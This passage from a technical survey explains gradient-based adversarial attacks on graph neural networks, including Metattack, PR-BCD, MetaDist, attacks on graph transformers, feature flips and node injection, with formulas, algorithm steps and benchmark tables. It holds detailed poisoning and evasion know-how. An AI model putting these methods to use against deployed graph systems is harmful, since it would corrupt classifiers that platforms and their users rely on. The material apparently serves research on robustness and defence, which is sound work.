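The attacker also needs a loss, and the labels of the test nodes are unknown. One version, Meta-Train, maximises the error on the labelled nodes. Meta-Self first trains a surrogate on the clean graph, uses it to predict the missing labels, and maximises the error on the unlabelled nodes as measured against those predictions. The rest of the algorithm is greedy:

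1. Start the surrogate, Nettack's linearised GCN, from random weights and train it on the current graph for 100 steps.
2. Backpropagate through the training to obtain the meta-gradient.
3. Reverse its sign for existing links, because these can only be removed.
4. Make the flip with the highest value that passes the degree test and leaves no node isolated, and start again.

Zügner and Günnemann changed 5% of the links, about 400 on Cora-ML, and retrained a GCN on the result. The table gives the GCN's error rate in per cent. "Fixed weights" is a gradient attack that leaves out the second part of the derivative, and DICE randomly removes links within classes and adds links between them.

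| Graph | Clean | DICE | Fixed weights | Meta-Train | Meta-Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| Citeseer | 28.5 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 30.3 | 34.6 |
| PolBlogs | 6.4 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 16.3 | 22.5 |

Without the second part, the gradient is nearly useless for this purpose and does less harm than DICE. On Citeseer, the GCN trained on the graph altered by Meta-Self was even less accurate than a classifier that ignored the links and used only the words. Predicted labels were also good enough for the attack. Compared with using predictions, giving the attacker the true labels of the test nodes lowered the error on Cora-ML to 21.0% but raised it on PolBlogs to 25.6%.

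Another experiment confirms that the attack works by changing the weights the GCN learns. Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML, then tested weights trained on one version of the graph on the other version. A GCN with weights from the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one. With weights from the altered graph, it was 52% accurate on the clean graph. Metattack is therefore much stronger as a poisoning attack than as an evasion attack.

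About 81% of the changes were added links, mostly between nodes of different classes. DICE also links nodes of different classes but does far less damage, so the difference in class can't fully explain the harm. Zügner and Günnemann left open what else makes these links so harmful.

They also tried a version that needs less memory and computation because it adds up ordinary gradients along the training run and doesn't store the run. It raised the error on Cora-ML to between 20.7% and 21.8%, depending on the loss. Both versions need an entry for every pair of nodes, which limited them to about 20,000 nodes on a common graphics card. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) has since applied the meta-gradient to link prediction.

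### Projected gradient descent: choosing all flips together

Metattack and FGA make one flip at a time and rarely have reason to undo it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, instead adjusted all possible flips at once and returned to whole links only at the end. They gave every pair of nodes a variable s, which is 1 if the attacker flips the pair and 0 otherwise, and then let it take any value in between. The altered graph has the entries

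A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ + sᵢⱼ for a missing link and A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ for an existing one.

Each round takes a gradient step on all the s and then projects them back onto the permitted set, where every s lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most the budget. If clipping the values to that range would leave their sum above the budget, the projection first subtracts the same number μ from each. Suppose three pairs have the values 1.1, 0.7 and 0.1 after a step and the budget is one flip. With μ = 0.4, they become 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which sum to 1. Bisection finds μ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

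After about 200 rounds, the attacker treats each s as the probability of a flip, draws 20 random sets of flips, discards those over budget and keeps the one that does the most damage. Sun and colleagues had instead rounded the largest weights. Sampling lets the attacker test several complete graphs on the real model, which guards against a solution that works only with fractional links.

With flips limited to 5% of the links, this attack raised the error of a GCN with fixed weights from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora. A greedy attack on the same model reached 25.2%, so choosing the flips together added 2.8 percentage points. Meta-Self reached only 22.7%, as expected, because it works by changing the weights learned in training, which were fixed here. Xu and colleagues also built a version for victims that retrain, which alternates gradient steps on the flips with steps that adjust the weights to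 reduce the damage. It raised the error to 30.8% on Cora, against 29.6% for Meta-Self, and to between 37.5% and 39.6% on Citeseer, against 39.7% for Meta-Self. They warned that the adjusted weights might be poor, which would account for part of the error.

The attack on fixed weights works poorly for poisoning. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) used it to alter Cora before training, and the GCN's accuracy afterwards was 83.7%, slightly higher than the 82.8% on the clean graph. With a margin-based loss instead, accuracy fell to 80.5%.

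### The memory problem and random blocks

All the gradient attacks above compute a derivative for every pair of nodes. For a graph of 170,000 nodes, that is

170,000² ≈ 28.9 billion entries, or about 116 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Storing each pair once would halve this, but an attack also has to keep intermediate results. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) report that a dense attack on PubMed takes about 20 gigabytes, although the matrix itself takes only 1.56 gigabytes. At the same ratio, an attack on a graph with 170,000 nodes would need about 1.5 terabytes. The existing links in arXiv, a citation graph of this size, fit into 23 megabytes.

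Geisler and colleagues took advantage of the fact that nearly all flip variables are zero in the end. Their method, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), keeps only a block of b pairs in memory:

1. Draw b pairs at random and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Compute the gradient for these pairs only, take a step, and project onto the budget as in the attack by Xu and colleagues.
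3. Discard the pairs whose probability is still zero and draw new ones in their place. If more than half the block is above zero, discard the lower half.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs and refine the probabilities of those that remain.
5. Sample whole flips from the probabilities.

A simpler variant, GR-BCD, flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block straight away.

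The search covers very little of the graph. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* used blocks of a million pairs for 200 rounds on the arXiv graph. Even if no pair had been repeated, the attack would have covered only about 1.4% of the 14.3 billion pairs. This works because a large graph has many harmful flips and the attacker doesn't need the best ones. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the links, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, GR-BCD to 62.2% and the dense attack to 66.2%, so using random blocks did not weaken the attack there. On larger graphs, small blocks did weaken it, though more rounds made up for some of the loss.

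Geisler and colleagues also found that the usual loss wastes much of a general attack's budget. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the true class. A node with p = 0.01 is already misclassified but gets a weight of 0.99, while a node with p = 0.6, which a flip or two might tip over, gets 0.4. The attack therefore keeps pushing nodes it has already won. Their replacement is

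L = tanh( highest score of a wrong class − score of the true class ),

which is steepest where the two scores are equal. Its slope is 1 there and only 0.07 once the scores are 2 apart. For greedy attacks, they used the cross-entropy but counted only nodes that the model still classified correctly, and on PubMed this doubled the loss of accuracy. The same rule hardly helped projected gradient descent. One likely reason is that a node stopped counting as soon as the model misclassified it, so the projection could take its flips away again.

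Training a GCN on the arXiv graph and attacking it took less than two minutes. On Products, a network of 2.4 million items sold online, changing about 2% of the links pushed accuracy below 60%, the level of a network that ignores links. Since 2% is over a million links, this result is more useful as a measure of the model's fragility than as an example of a plausible attack. The targeted attacks are closer to a real threat. They were tested on a citation graph with 111 million nodes against PPRGo, a GNN designed for very large graphs that replaces repeated averaging with a single weighted sum. Changing at most a quarter as many links as each target had was enough to get about 90% of the targets misclassified, and the attack used 11 gigabytes of memory.

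PR-BCD has become a standard component of other attacks. For example, *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combines PR-BCD's random blocks with meta-gradients so that poisoning attacks can also handle larger graphs.

### MetaDist: a better loss for poisoning

Metattack has the same problem with cross-entropy. It also predicts the missing labels only once, on the clean graph, and treats every prediction as certain. Peng and Xu changed both the loss and the labels in MetaDist, which they published at the AAAI conference in 2026.

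MetaDist uses two surrogates. The teacher starts out trained on the clean graph, and the attacker trains the student afresh on the current, altered graph in each round. For every unlabelled node, the teacher gives a probability p_c for each class c and the student gives q_c. The attack looks for the flip that most increases their disagreement, measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence

L = Σ q_c · log( q_c / p_c ),

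averaged over the nodes. A teacher trained only on the clean graph would become unreliable as the graph changed, and one retrained on the altered graph would simply agree with the student. In each round, Peng and Xu therefore move the teacher by a single small step, using the gradient from the end of the student's training.

As a simple example, suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.95. The table shows how strongly each loss pulls on a node, measured by the total size of its derivative with respect to the student's two scores. GraD, an attack from 2023, had already replaced log q with q.

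| Student's probability for the correct class | Cross-entropy (Metattack) | Plain probability (GraD) | Reverse divergence (MetaDist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Cross-entropy has the largest gradients on nodes that are already misclassified, while GraD and MetaDist concentrate on nodes whose classification is still uncertain. MetaDist keeps pushing a node for a while after its prediction has changed, which makes the model more confident in the error. In the tests, nodes misclassified after GraD mostly had a confidence of 0.4 to 0.7 in the wrong class, while MetaDist pushed many close to 1. Peng and Xu also credit the size of MetaDist's gradient, which was more than ten times that of GraD in their measurements. This is less convincing, because multiplying every gradient by ten doesn't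 change which flip comes first.

The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a GCN trained after changes to 5% of the links. The fourth column shows, for each graph, the strongest of ten earlier attacks.

| Graph | Clean | Meta-Self | Best earlier attack | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.8 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| Citeseer | 72.1 | 68.3 | 60.5 | 57.6 |
| PolBlogs | 95.2 | 77.6 | 74.0 | 68.1 |
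| Cora-ML | 85.6 | 80.6 | 75.4 | 73.8 |

MetaDist was the most effective attack on all four graphs, and remained so when the victim was a GAT, though its lead there on Cora-ML was 0.04 points. GraD, which changed only the loss, had already made most of the progress since Meta-Self on Cora and Citeseer. The loss also matters most within MetaDist. Replacing the reverse divergence with the ordinary one raised the victim's accuracy on Cora from 67.2% to 75.0%, almost the level under Meta-Self. Keeping the teacher fixed raised it to only 68.4%, a difference within the variation between training runs. The changing teacher contributed more on Citeseer and PolBlogs, about four points on each.

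### Attacks without labels

Metattack, PR-BCD and MetaDist all need some labels, whereas DeepWalk and LINE learn without any. The same is true of GNNs trained by contrastive learning, and attacks on these models are the closest successors of the attacks on embeddings. Contrastive training makes two altered copies of the graph, called views, for instance by dropping some links at random. The GNN computes a vector for each node in both views, and training pulls the two vectors of the same node together and pushes those of different nodes apart. A typical loss for node i is

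Lᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ),

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between node i in the first view and node j in the second. With three nodes, if node i has a similarity of 2 to itself and 0 to the others, its loss is 0.24. If a changed link lowers the 2 to 1, the loss rises to 0.55.

*Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (2022) uses this loss as the attacker's target. The attack, CLGA, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjacency matrices of both views and flips the links that would raise the loss most. Like Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on DeepWalk, it aims to make the model's own training objective as bad as possible, but it needs neither a co-occurrence matrix nor estimates of eigenvalues because a GNN is a differentiable function of A. The paper reports that the attack also works on other methods of learning node vectors.

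A higher training loss still doesn't guarantee worse results on the task that later uses the vectors. An attacker with labels knows what that task is. *VGFL-SA* (2025), a contrastive attack on systems in which several organisations train a GNN together without pooling their data, notes that attacks using labels tend to do better and that there are still few attacks that work without them. An attacker with labels can treat a contrastively trained model much like any other GNN, and *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) tests such models with PR-BCD and the attack by Xu and colleagues.

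Contrastive losses are also used in attacks with labels. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) trains Metattack's surrogate with an added contrastive loss, so that the surrogate also learns from the unlabelled nodes. This was the strongest earlier attack on PolBlogs in Peng and Xu's comparison.

### Graph transformers

An attacker can differentiate a GCN's output with respect to A because A appears directly in the formula. Graph transformers, a newer type of GNN, let every node draw on every other node, linked or not, and many of them receive information about the links only through codes that describe each node's position. Some of these codes have no useful derivative. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025) replaced these codes with smooth versions and built the first gradient attacks tailored to graph transformers.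 Each replacement had to give exactly the same output as the original when every entry of A was 0 or 1, change continuously between those values, and add little computing time.

Graphormer, one of the five models Foth and colleagues attacked, has a learned number b for each distance between two nodes, measured as a whole number of links. To allow distances in between, they gave a link of weight a the length 1/a, so a full link has length 1, a link of weight 0.4 has length 2.5, and an absent link is infinitely long. They then interpolated between the learned numbers, so a distance of 2.5 gets the average of b₂ and b₃. Some changes in a link's weight still don't affect the distance. If two nodes are three links apart, a new link between them shortens the path only when its weight exceeds 1/3. Below that, the attacker gets a gradient only from Graphormer's other encoding, the number of links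 per node.

Two other models, SAN and GPS, use eigenvectors of a matrix computed from A. Eigenvectors are hard to differentiate because their signs are arbitrary, and when two eigenvalues are equal, the choice of eigenvectors is arbitrary too. Foth and colleagues used perturbation theory to estimate how the eigenvectors change, as Bojchevski and Günnemann had done for DeepWalk. A fourth model, GRIT, uses the probabilities of random walks of different lengths. These come from powers of D⁻¹A, the matrix DeepWalk is based on, and are already smooth, so the attack can use them unchanged. The fifth, Polynormer, has no position codes, but some of its layers restrict attention to linked nodes. In those layers, the attack adds the logarithm of the link's weight to the attention score, which leaves the score unchanged for full links and excludes absent links from attention.

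With these changes, PR-BCD can attack all five models. Foth and colleagues ran evasion attacks on 50 test graphs per dataset. One task was to recognise fake news from the tree of users who had retweeted a story, and the attacker could attach users from other trees. Changes amounting to 2% of the links halved the accuracy of some models. A plain GCN withstood the attacks considerably better than several of the transformers on this task, but SAN was surprisingly robust. On another task, assigning nodes to clusters, all the transformers were more robust than the older GNNs to attacks with small budgets.

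The tailored attacks were usually stronger than attacks computed on a GCN and then transferred. In classifying Reddit discussion threads, however, the transferred attack did more damage to SAN than the attack designed for it. The approximate eigenvectors may have made the gradient too noisy. On the same task, a random search allowed the same number of model queries had little effect on any of the transformers, so even an imperfect gradient was useful.

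## How are node features attacked?

Feature attacks are possible only against models that take the feature matrix X as input, such as the GCN. DeepWalk and LINE ignore X, so when Zügner and colleagues tried Nettack on DeepWalk, they changed only links. The derivative with respect to X is simpler than the one for links.

### The gradient with respect to X

Nettack's simplified GCN gives a target t the scores in row t of Â²XW. Let L again be the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class, and let rᵢ be the weight of feature i for that wrong class minus its weight for the true one. Then

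L = Σᵤ Σᵢ [Â²]ₜᵤ · Xᵤᵢ · rᵢ,

where u runs over the nodes and i over the features, and the derivative is

∂L/∂Xᵤᵢ = [Â²]ₜᵤ · rᵢ.

The first factor measures how much node u counts in the target's prediction, and the second measures how strongly feature i favours the wrong class. The first factor is zero if u is more than two links from the target, so changing u's features has no effect while the weights W stay fixed. If the victim retrains, the features of distant training nodes can still affect the prediction because they influence W.

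In the graph of four papers, the row of Â² for paper 4 is (0.10, 0.10, 0.27, 0.38). Suppose r is 1 for the word "neural" and −2 for "theorem". Then L is −0.81, so the model classifies paper 4 correctly. Three changes would raise L.

| Change | Derivative | Effect on L |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "theorem" from paper 4 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Remove "theorem" from paper 3 | −0.53 | +0.53 |
| Add "neural" to paper 4 | +0.38 | +0.38 |

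Making both changes to paper 4 brings L to about 0.31, and the model misclassifies the paper. An attacker who can't edit paper 4 can only make the change to paper 3, which leaves L at −0.28.

L is linear in X, so the derivative gives the exact effect of flipping a feature, and the effects of several flips add up until a different wrong class scores highest. L is not linear in A, which is why Zügner and colleagues could use gradients for features after rejecting them for links. In a GCN with ReLU, a feature change can switch hidden units on or off, so the gradient is again an approximation, but it is still nonzero only for nodes within two links of the target.

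### Continuous and binary features

Some features are continuous. PubMed, for example, describes each paper by TF-IDF values, which weight a word's frequency by its rarity across all papers. Here the attacker can apply the signed step of Goodfellow and colleagues directly to X, or take a step along the gradient itself:

X′ = X + δ · G / ‖G‖.

G is the table of derivatives and ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so δ sets the size of the whole change. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and scales the total change back to size δ whenever it exceeds δ.

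The word features in Cora and Citeseer are usually binary, so a change from 0 to 0.1 has no meaning, and rounding would undo it. The attacker instead flips entries between 0 and 1, choosing them by their derivatives, as FGA chooses links. A hundred flips give δ a size of √100 = 10.

### Nettack's word changes

In each round, Nettack compares the best permitted link flip with the best permitted feature flip and makes whichever raises L more.

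Removing a word is always permitted, since it can't create an odd combination. To decide which words the attacker may add, Zügner and colleagues built a second graph whose nodes are the words, with a link between two words if they occur together in at least one paper. A random walker starts at one of the paper's own words and takes one step. The probability that it arrives at word i is

p(i) = (1/|S|) · Σ Eᵢⱼ / dⱼ, summed over the words j in S,

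where S is the set of the paper's original words, Eᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j have occurred together, and dⱼ is the number of words that have occurred with j. The attacker may add word i if p(i) is more than half of the highest value possible for that paper.

Suppose a paper contains "bayesian", which has appeared alongside 10 other words, and "approach", which has appeared alongside 1,000. The highest possible score is ½ · (1/10 + 1/1,000), or about 0.05, and the threshold is half that, about 0.025. A new word that has appeared with "bayesian" but not "approach" scores 0.05 and passes. If it has appeared only with "approach", it scores 0.0005 and fails, because appearing with such a common word is little evidence that it fits the paper.

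The test changed which words the attack used. In papers on neural networks, the unrestricted attack often changed "david", a word that no paper in the class had contained. With the test, it tended to use "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which occurred at least 25 times in the class. But the test only checks pairs of words, so a set of words can pass even if no sensible abstract could contain them all.

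Changing only links raised the surrogate's loss more than changing only words, likely because a new link brings in all the words of another paper and reduces the weight of the target's own words, while a single word is one of many. Changing both was the strongest attack and needed about three changes to misclassify a target.

### The separation principle

Nettack looks for the few words that matter to one target. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, asked instead which change ΔX to the whole feature matrix shifts a GCN's scores the most. With the ReLU left out and two layers, the problem is

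maximise ‖Â² ΔX W‖₂, where the squared entries of ΔX sum to at most γ,

and ‖·‖₂ is the largest singular value. The solution is a formula:

ΔX = √γ · v wᵀ, with vᵢ = √(dᵢ / Σₖ dₖ).

Here dᵢ is node i's number of links plus one, and w is the unit-length combination of features that affects the scores most (the top left singular vector of W). "Separation" means that v depends only on the graph and w only on the weights.

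The square root comes from the way a GCN averages. Multiplying by Â leaves the pattern √d unchanged, because

Σⱼ √dⱼ / √(dᵢdⱼ) = dᵢ / √dᵢ = √dᵢ,

where j runs over node i and its neighbours. In a connected graph, every pattern at right angles to this one shrinks, so a change spread in proportion to √d survives any number of layers at full strength. In the small graph, where d is 3, 3, 4 and 2, the four papers get changes of relative size 0.50, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.41. A hub with d = 100 gets five times the change of a node with d = 4.

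The attack moves all nodes in the same feature direction, which pushes all their scores towards the same classes. It needs the model's weights but no labels. Mafi and colleagues tried both w and −w and kept the more harmful. The table shows how many percentage points a GCN's accuracy drops under this attack, one gradient step, and 40 steps of projected gradient descent, all with δ = 10.

| Graph | Features | Formula | One gradient step | 40 gradient steps |
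|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Binary | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| Citeseer | Binary | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | Continuous | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | Continuous | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

Cora-ML has about 8.1 million feature entries, so a δ of 10 means a typical change of 0.0035 per entry. These small changes add up, as they do in attacks on images. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack apparently gave word indicators fractional values, which no real text could produce.

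Projected gradient descent did the most damage on all four graphs, so the formula's main advantage is speed. The formula did more damage on three other graphs, which are small, heterophilous graphs of university web pages, by 6.5 to 11.9 points. But projected gradient descent searches a set that contains the formula's solution, so it must have done worse because its search went badly, and its results on these graphs varied widely between runs. The theorem also doesn't cover these graphs, because in the proof the largest eigenvalue of Â is exactly 1, while Mafi and colleagues report values above 2.2, possibly because links between web pages have a direction.

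They also tested the two factors separately. On Cora-ML, the full formula lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 28.1%. Replacing v with a random pattern left it at 74.3%, and replacing w with a random direction left it at 85.4%. The random-pattern result overstates the importance of the degrees, because the pattern's mixed signs make the changes to neighbouring nodes partly cancel when the GCN averages them. A uniform pattern, which changes every node equally, came within 3 to 10 points of the formula. Most of the damage therefore comes from finding the right direction and moving all nodes along it together.

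For a single target, the best v is proportional to column t of Â², and the best w is proportional to r. Their product is the derivative [Â²]ₜᵤ · rᵢ from the start of this section. The targeted attack therefore uses the linear model's gradient, written out by hand instead of computed by backpropagation, although Mafi and colleagues call it gradient-free. With five word flips on Cora papers, the attack succeeded on 23.0% of targets, against 19.5% for Nettack restricted to words and 13.0% for IG-Attack, which averages gradients along the path from 0 to 1. The lead over Nettack is seven targets out of 200 (40 in each of five runs). Since both methods rank words by the same kind of derivative, the lead probably comes from Nettack's co-occurrence test or its separate surrogate. The formula took 5 milliseconds per target, and Nettack took 352.

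The paper also uses the formula in a defence that trains the GCN to keep its outputs stable when the features move along w. This raised accuracy on Cora under the attack from 16.0% to 41.3%. Mafi and colleagues did not test the defence against attacks designed to get around it. The 16.0% figure is puzzling, because an undefended GCN kept 65.4% accuracy when they tested the same attack at the same δ on a different split of the data.

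### Feature attacks in the 2026 benchmark

In an appendix to their benchmark, Ngo and colleagues ran feature versions of five attacks on four undefended GNNs. Nettack was the strongest, with an average rank of 1.52, followed by FGA with 2.56. The attacks succeeded on 94.85% of low-degree nodes but only 11.92% of high-degree ones, presumably because a node with many neighbours gets most of its score from other nodes' features.

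The next table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN with fixed weights misclassified after a single change. PGD is the attack by Xu and colleagues, and SGA computes its gradients on a small subgraph around the target.

| Attack | Cora, features | Cora, links | PubMed, features | PubMed, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 27.2 | 27.9 | 36.8 | 35.6 |
| Nettack | 29.3 | 29.6 | 35.2 | 33.7 |
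| PGD | 29.6 | 29.3 | 35.1 | 34.1 |
| PR-BCD | 31.1 | 32.1 | 30.1 | 29.6 |
| SGA | 28.5 | 26.3 | 35.1 | 34.3 |

Ngo and colleagues conclude that feature attacks largely mirror link attacks. The match is suspiciously close, given that Zügner and colleagues found changing words clearly less effective than changing links. With five changes on Cora, the feature version of Nettack reached 63.3% in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, over three times the rate that Mafi and colleagues measured. Part of the gap may arise because the two studies chose their targets differently, or because the benchmark's feature versions could still flip links. Until someone settles this, the benchmark is weak evidence that changing a word does as much harm as changing a link.

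### Adding new nodes

Most attackers can't edit other people's profiles or links, but they can often open a new account easily. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) defines node injection as adding invented nodes with their own links while leaving all existing nodes, features and links unchanged. Each new node adds a row and a column to A and a row to X. The attacker has to choose both the node's links and its features, and the derivative given earlier applies to the new row of X as to any other.

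Suppose the attacker adds a fifth paper to the small graph, links it to paper 4 and gives it only the word "neural". With the same weights as before, L rises from −0.81 to −0.38, so the attack fails. If the features were continuous and the attacker could enter a 3 instead of a 1, L would reach 0.30 and the attack would succeed. A budget that counts changed entries can't rule this out, since a new node has no original features to compare with. The attack therefore needs other limits, such as a permitted range for each feature or a requirement that new nodes resemble the old ones.

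The choices of links and features for a new node also depend on each other. A new node with an empty feature row contributes nothing of its own to the target's scores, so the attacker can't yet use the gradient to find useful links. If the node has no links, its feature gradient is zero for every target. An attacker can start with provisional links and then alternate between improving the links and the features.

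Many injection methods avoid gradients through the victim and use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own attempts. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning* trains such a program to generate the features and pick the links using only the victim's prediction scores. *JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning, but emphasises making new nodes blend in, both individually and in the structures they form. *PEANUT* (2026) requires the victim's node embeddings, but no surrogate, reinforcement learning or repeated optimisation. It reports results that match or beat those of strong rivals with much less computation.

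### Features made from text

In many graphs, each row of X is the output of a text encoder, a program that turns text such as a paper's abstract or a user's biography into a vector. The attacker can use a gradient to find a more harmful vector, but can only submit text. Most vectors don't correspond to any text, and changing one word can change many entries of the vector at once. The attacker therefore has to search for wording whose vector is close to the desired one, and may not know which encoder the victim uses. The same problem arises in injection attacks such as the one in *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), where a new node's features have to come from an actual text.

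Attacks on text therefore tend to start from the words. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) judges that Nettack's feature changes don't carry over to text, and uses edits that leave the text looking the same on screen. With edits limited to 10% of the average text length, one of these methods, reordering the underlying characters, harmed two language models that also read the graph far more than Metattack's link changes did. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) changes both text and links. In one test on GIN, a GNN that sums over neighbours, text changes alone lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 84.4%, link changes alone to 77.0%, and both together to 63.0%.

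*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, using ten graphs of papers, web pages, social media and products. Its evasion attacks either used gradients from a GCN to change links amounting to 20% of the total, or used a language model to replace the texts of 40% of the test nodes. Plain GNNs such as the GCN were vulnerable to the link changes but fairly stable under the text changes. GNNs built to resist link attacks showed the opposite pattern, as did language models fine-tuned to classify a node from its own and its neighbours' texts. GNNGuard, which ignores links between dissimilar nodes, was among the best against link changes but did badly against text changes, perhaps because replacing a node's text makes its genuine neighbours look dissimilar to it.

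In the poisoning test, Lei and colleagues replaced the texts of 80% of the training nodes. On Citeseer, the fine-tuned language model lost 25% of its accuracy, while most GNNs lost only 5% to 10%. Only a tenth of the nodes were training nodes, so the attack left 92% of all texts intact. A GNN could still average over these, which limited the damage.

The effect of link changes also depended on the type of graph. They did little harm to the most robust models on PubMed, where the text alone is enough to classify most papers. The same models suffered significantly on product networks, where neighbours add a lot of information.

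These results don't show how a gradient attack on text would compare with one on links, because the text attack replaced whole texts without using gradients. Lei and colleagues left out gradient-based and word-level text attacks because they transfer poorly from one model to another. There is also no natural way to equate replacing one text with changing a number of links.

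## Do gradients pick the right edges?

The gradient for a link gives the effect of a very small change in that link, with every other link unchanged. The attacker wants to know how many more nodes the model will misclassify after a whole set of flips. The gradient can be a good guide to this, as when Dai and colleagues allowed only one deletion, or a poor one, as in Bojchevski and Günnemann's test on DeepWalk, where its correlation with the true loss was 0.11, compared with 0.90 for their formula.

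An attack's damage can differ from what the gradient predicts for four reasons. The loss can curve as a link's weight goes from 0 to 1, the effect of one flip can depend on others, the loss can be a poor substitute for accuracy, and rounding fractional links to 0 or 1 can undo part of the attack.

### Curvature

Let f(a) be the attacker's loss when a missing link has weight a. If f is smooth, then

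f(1) − f(0) = f′(0) + ½ f″(c), for some c between 0 and 1.

A gradient attack uses f′(0) and ignores the other term. On an image, the attacker can make the ignored term as small as necessary by taking smaller steps, since halving the step divides the term by about four. A link is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot take a smaller step. Flipping the link that the attack selects may therefore fail to move the attacker's objective in the intended direction, as *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) states in a proposition.

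In the earlier example of averaged votes, the gradient correctly predicted that a new link would lower the target's score, but it put the drop at 1 when the true drop was 0.75. With a ReLU, the gradient can miss an effect completely. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that ReLU(x) rises by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, although its gradient at 0 is 0. The gradient can also have the wrong sign. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) found links in Cora-ML for which the gradient predicted that a flip would lower the loss, but the actual flip raised it.

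### Interaction between flips

Suppose a hidden ReLU unit has an input of −1. Adding either of two missing links would raise that input by 1, and the target's score falls by three times the unit's output.

| Links added | Input | Output | Change in the target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The gradient is zero for both links. Adding either one alone doesn't change the score, but adding both cuts it by 3. An attacker who ranks links one at a time will never find this pair, even with a perfect estimate of each single flip's effect.

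Recomputing the gradient after every flip, as FGA does, helps only if the attacker has a reason to make the first flip. If each link added 1.2 instead of 1, one flip would bring the input to 0.2 and lower the score by 0.6. The gradient on the clean graph would still be zero, so FGA would overlook the link. An attacker who tried the whole flip would notice the drop, and the recomputed gradient for the other link would then be −3.6. *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* (2022) criticises GradArgmax, the gradient attack of Dai and colleagues, because it can run into zero gradients and ignores the benefit that a flip brings only later.

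Attacks that adjust many links together, such as PR-BCD, handle this case somewhat better. If both links in the table had a weight of 0.6, the unit's input would be 0.2 and both links would have a gradient of −3. But PR-BCD starts all its flip probabilities at zero, where this unit contributes no gradient to either link, so some other part of the network would have to raise the probabilities first.

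It's hard to tell how often this matters. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled pairs of flips in Cora-ML and, for every node they examined, found several pairs that had one effect separately and the opposite effect together. They chose flips that shared a node because those are most likely to interact, and they didn't report how often the effect reversed. Several cases among thousands of possible pairs per node show that the problem exists, but not that it undermines the flips an attack would actually choose.

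### The wrong loss

Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the attacker has to differentiate a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. Maximizing cross-entropy wastes budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies, and on large graphs Geisler and colleagues often saw it rise while accuracy did not change.

The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on images, ignores nodes that are already misclassified, but this isn't enough because it gives equal weight to every node that is still classified correctly. Suppose the attacker can flip three edges, and the graph contains three nodes that would each take one flip to misclassify and one that would take ten. The loss doesn't favor the three easy nodes, so in the worst case the attacker uses all three flips on the fourth node without changing its class.

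Geisler and colleagues therefore require a loss to ignore nodes that are already misclassified and to favour correctly classified nodes close to the decision boundary. They proved that a greedy attack with such a loss does as much damage as possible if the nodes don't influence one another and the number of edge flips needed to misclassify a node depends only on its margin. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real graph. Their tanh loss relaxes the first requirement to keep misclassified nodes from becoming correctly classified again.

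### Back to whole links

Attacks that let links take fractional weights can find solutions that no real graph can match. Suppose an attacker can flip one link and has two targets like the one in the voting example. Flipping one whole link lowers one target's score by 0.75. Flipping half a link for each target lowers each score by 0.43, or 0.86 in total, so the optimiser selects the two halves. If the attacker then treats each half as a 50% chance of a flip, a quarter of the draws contain no flip and another quarter contain two, which exceeds the budget. The remaining half contain one flip and lower the total by 0.75, the same as flipping one whole link.

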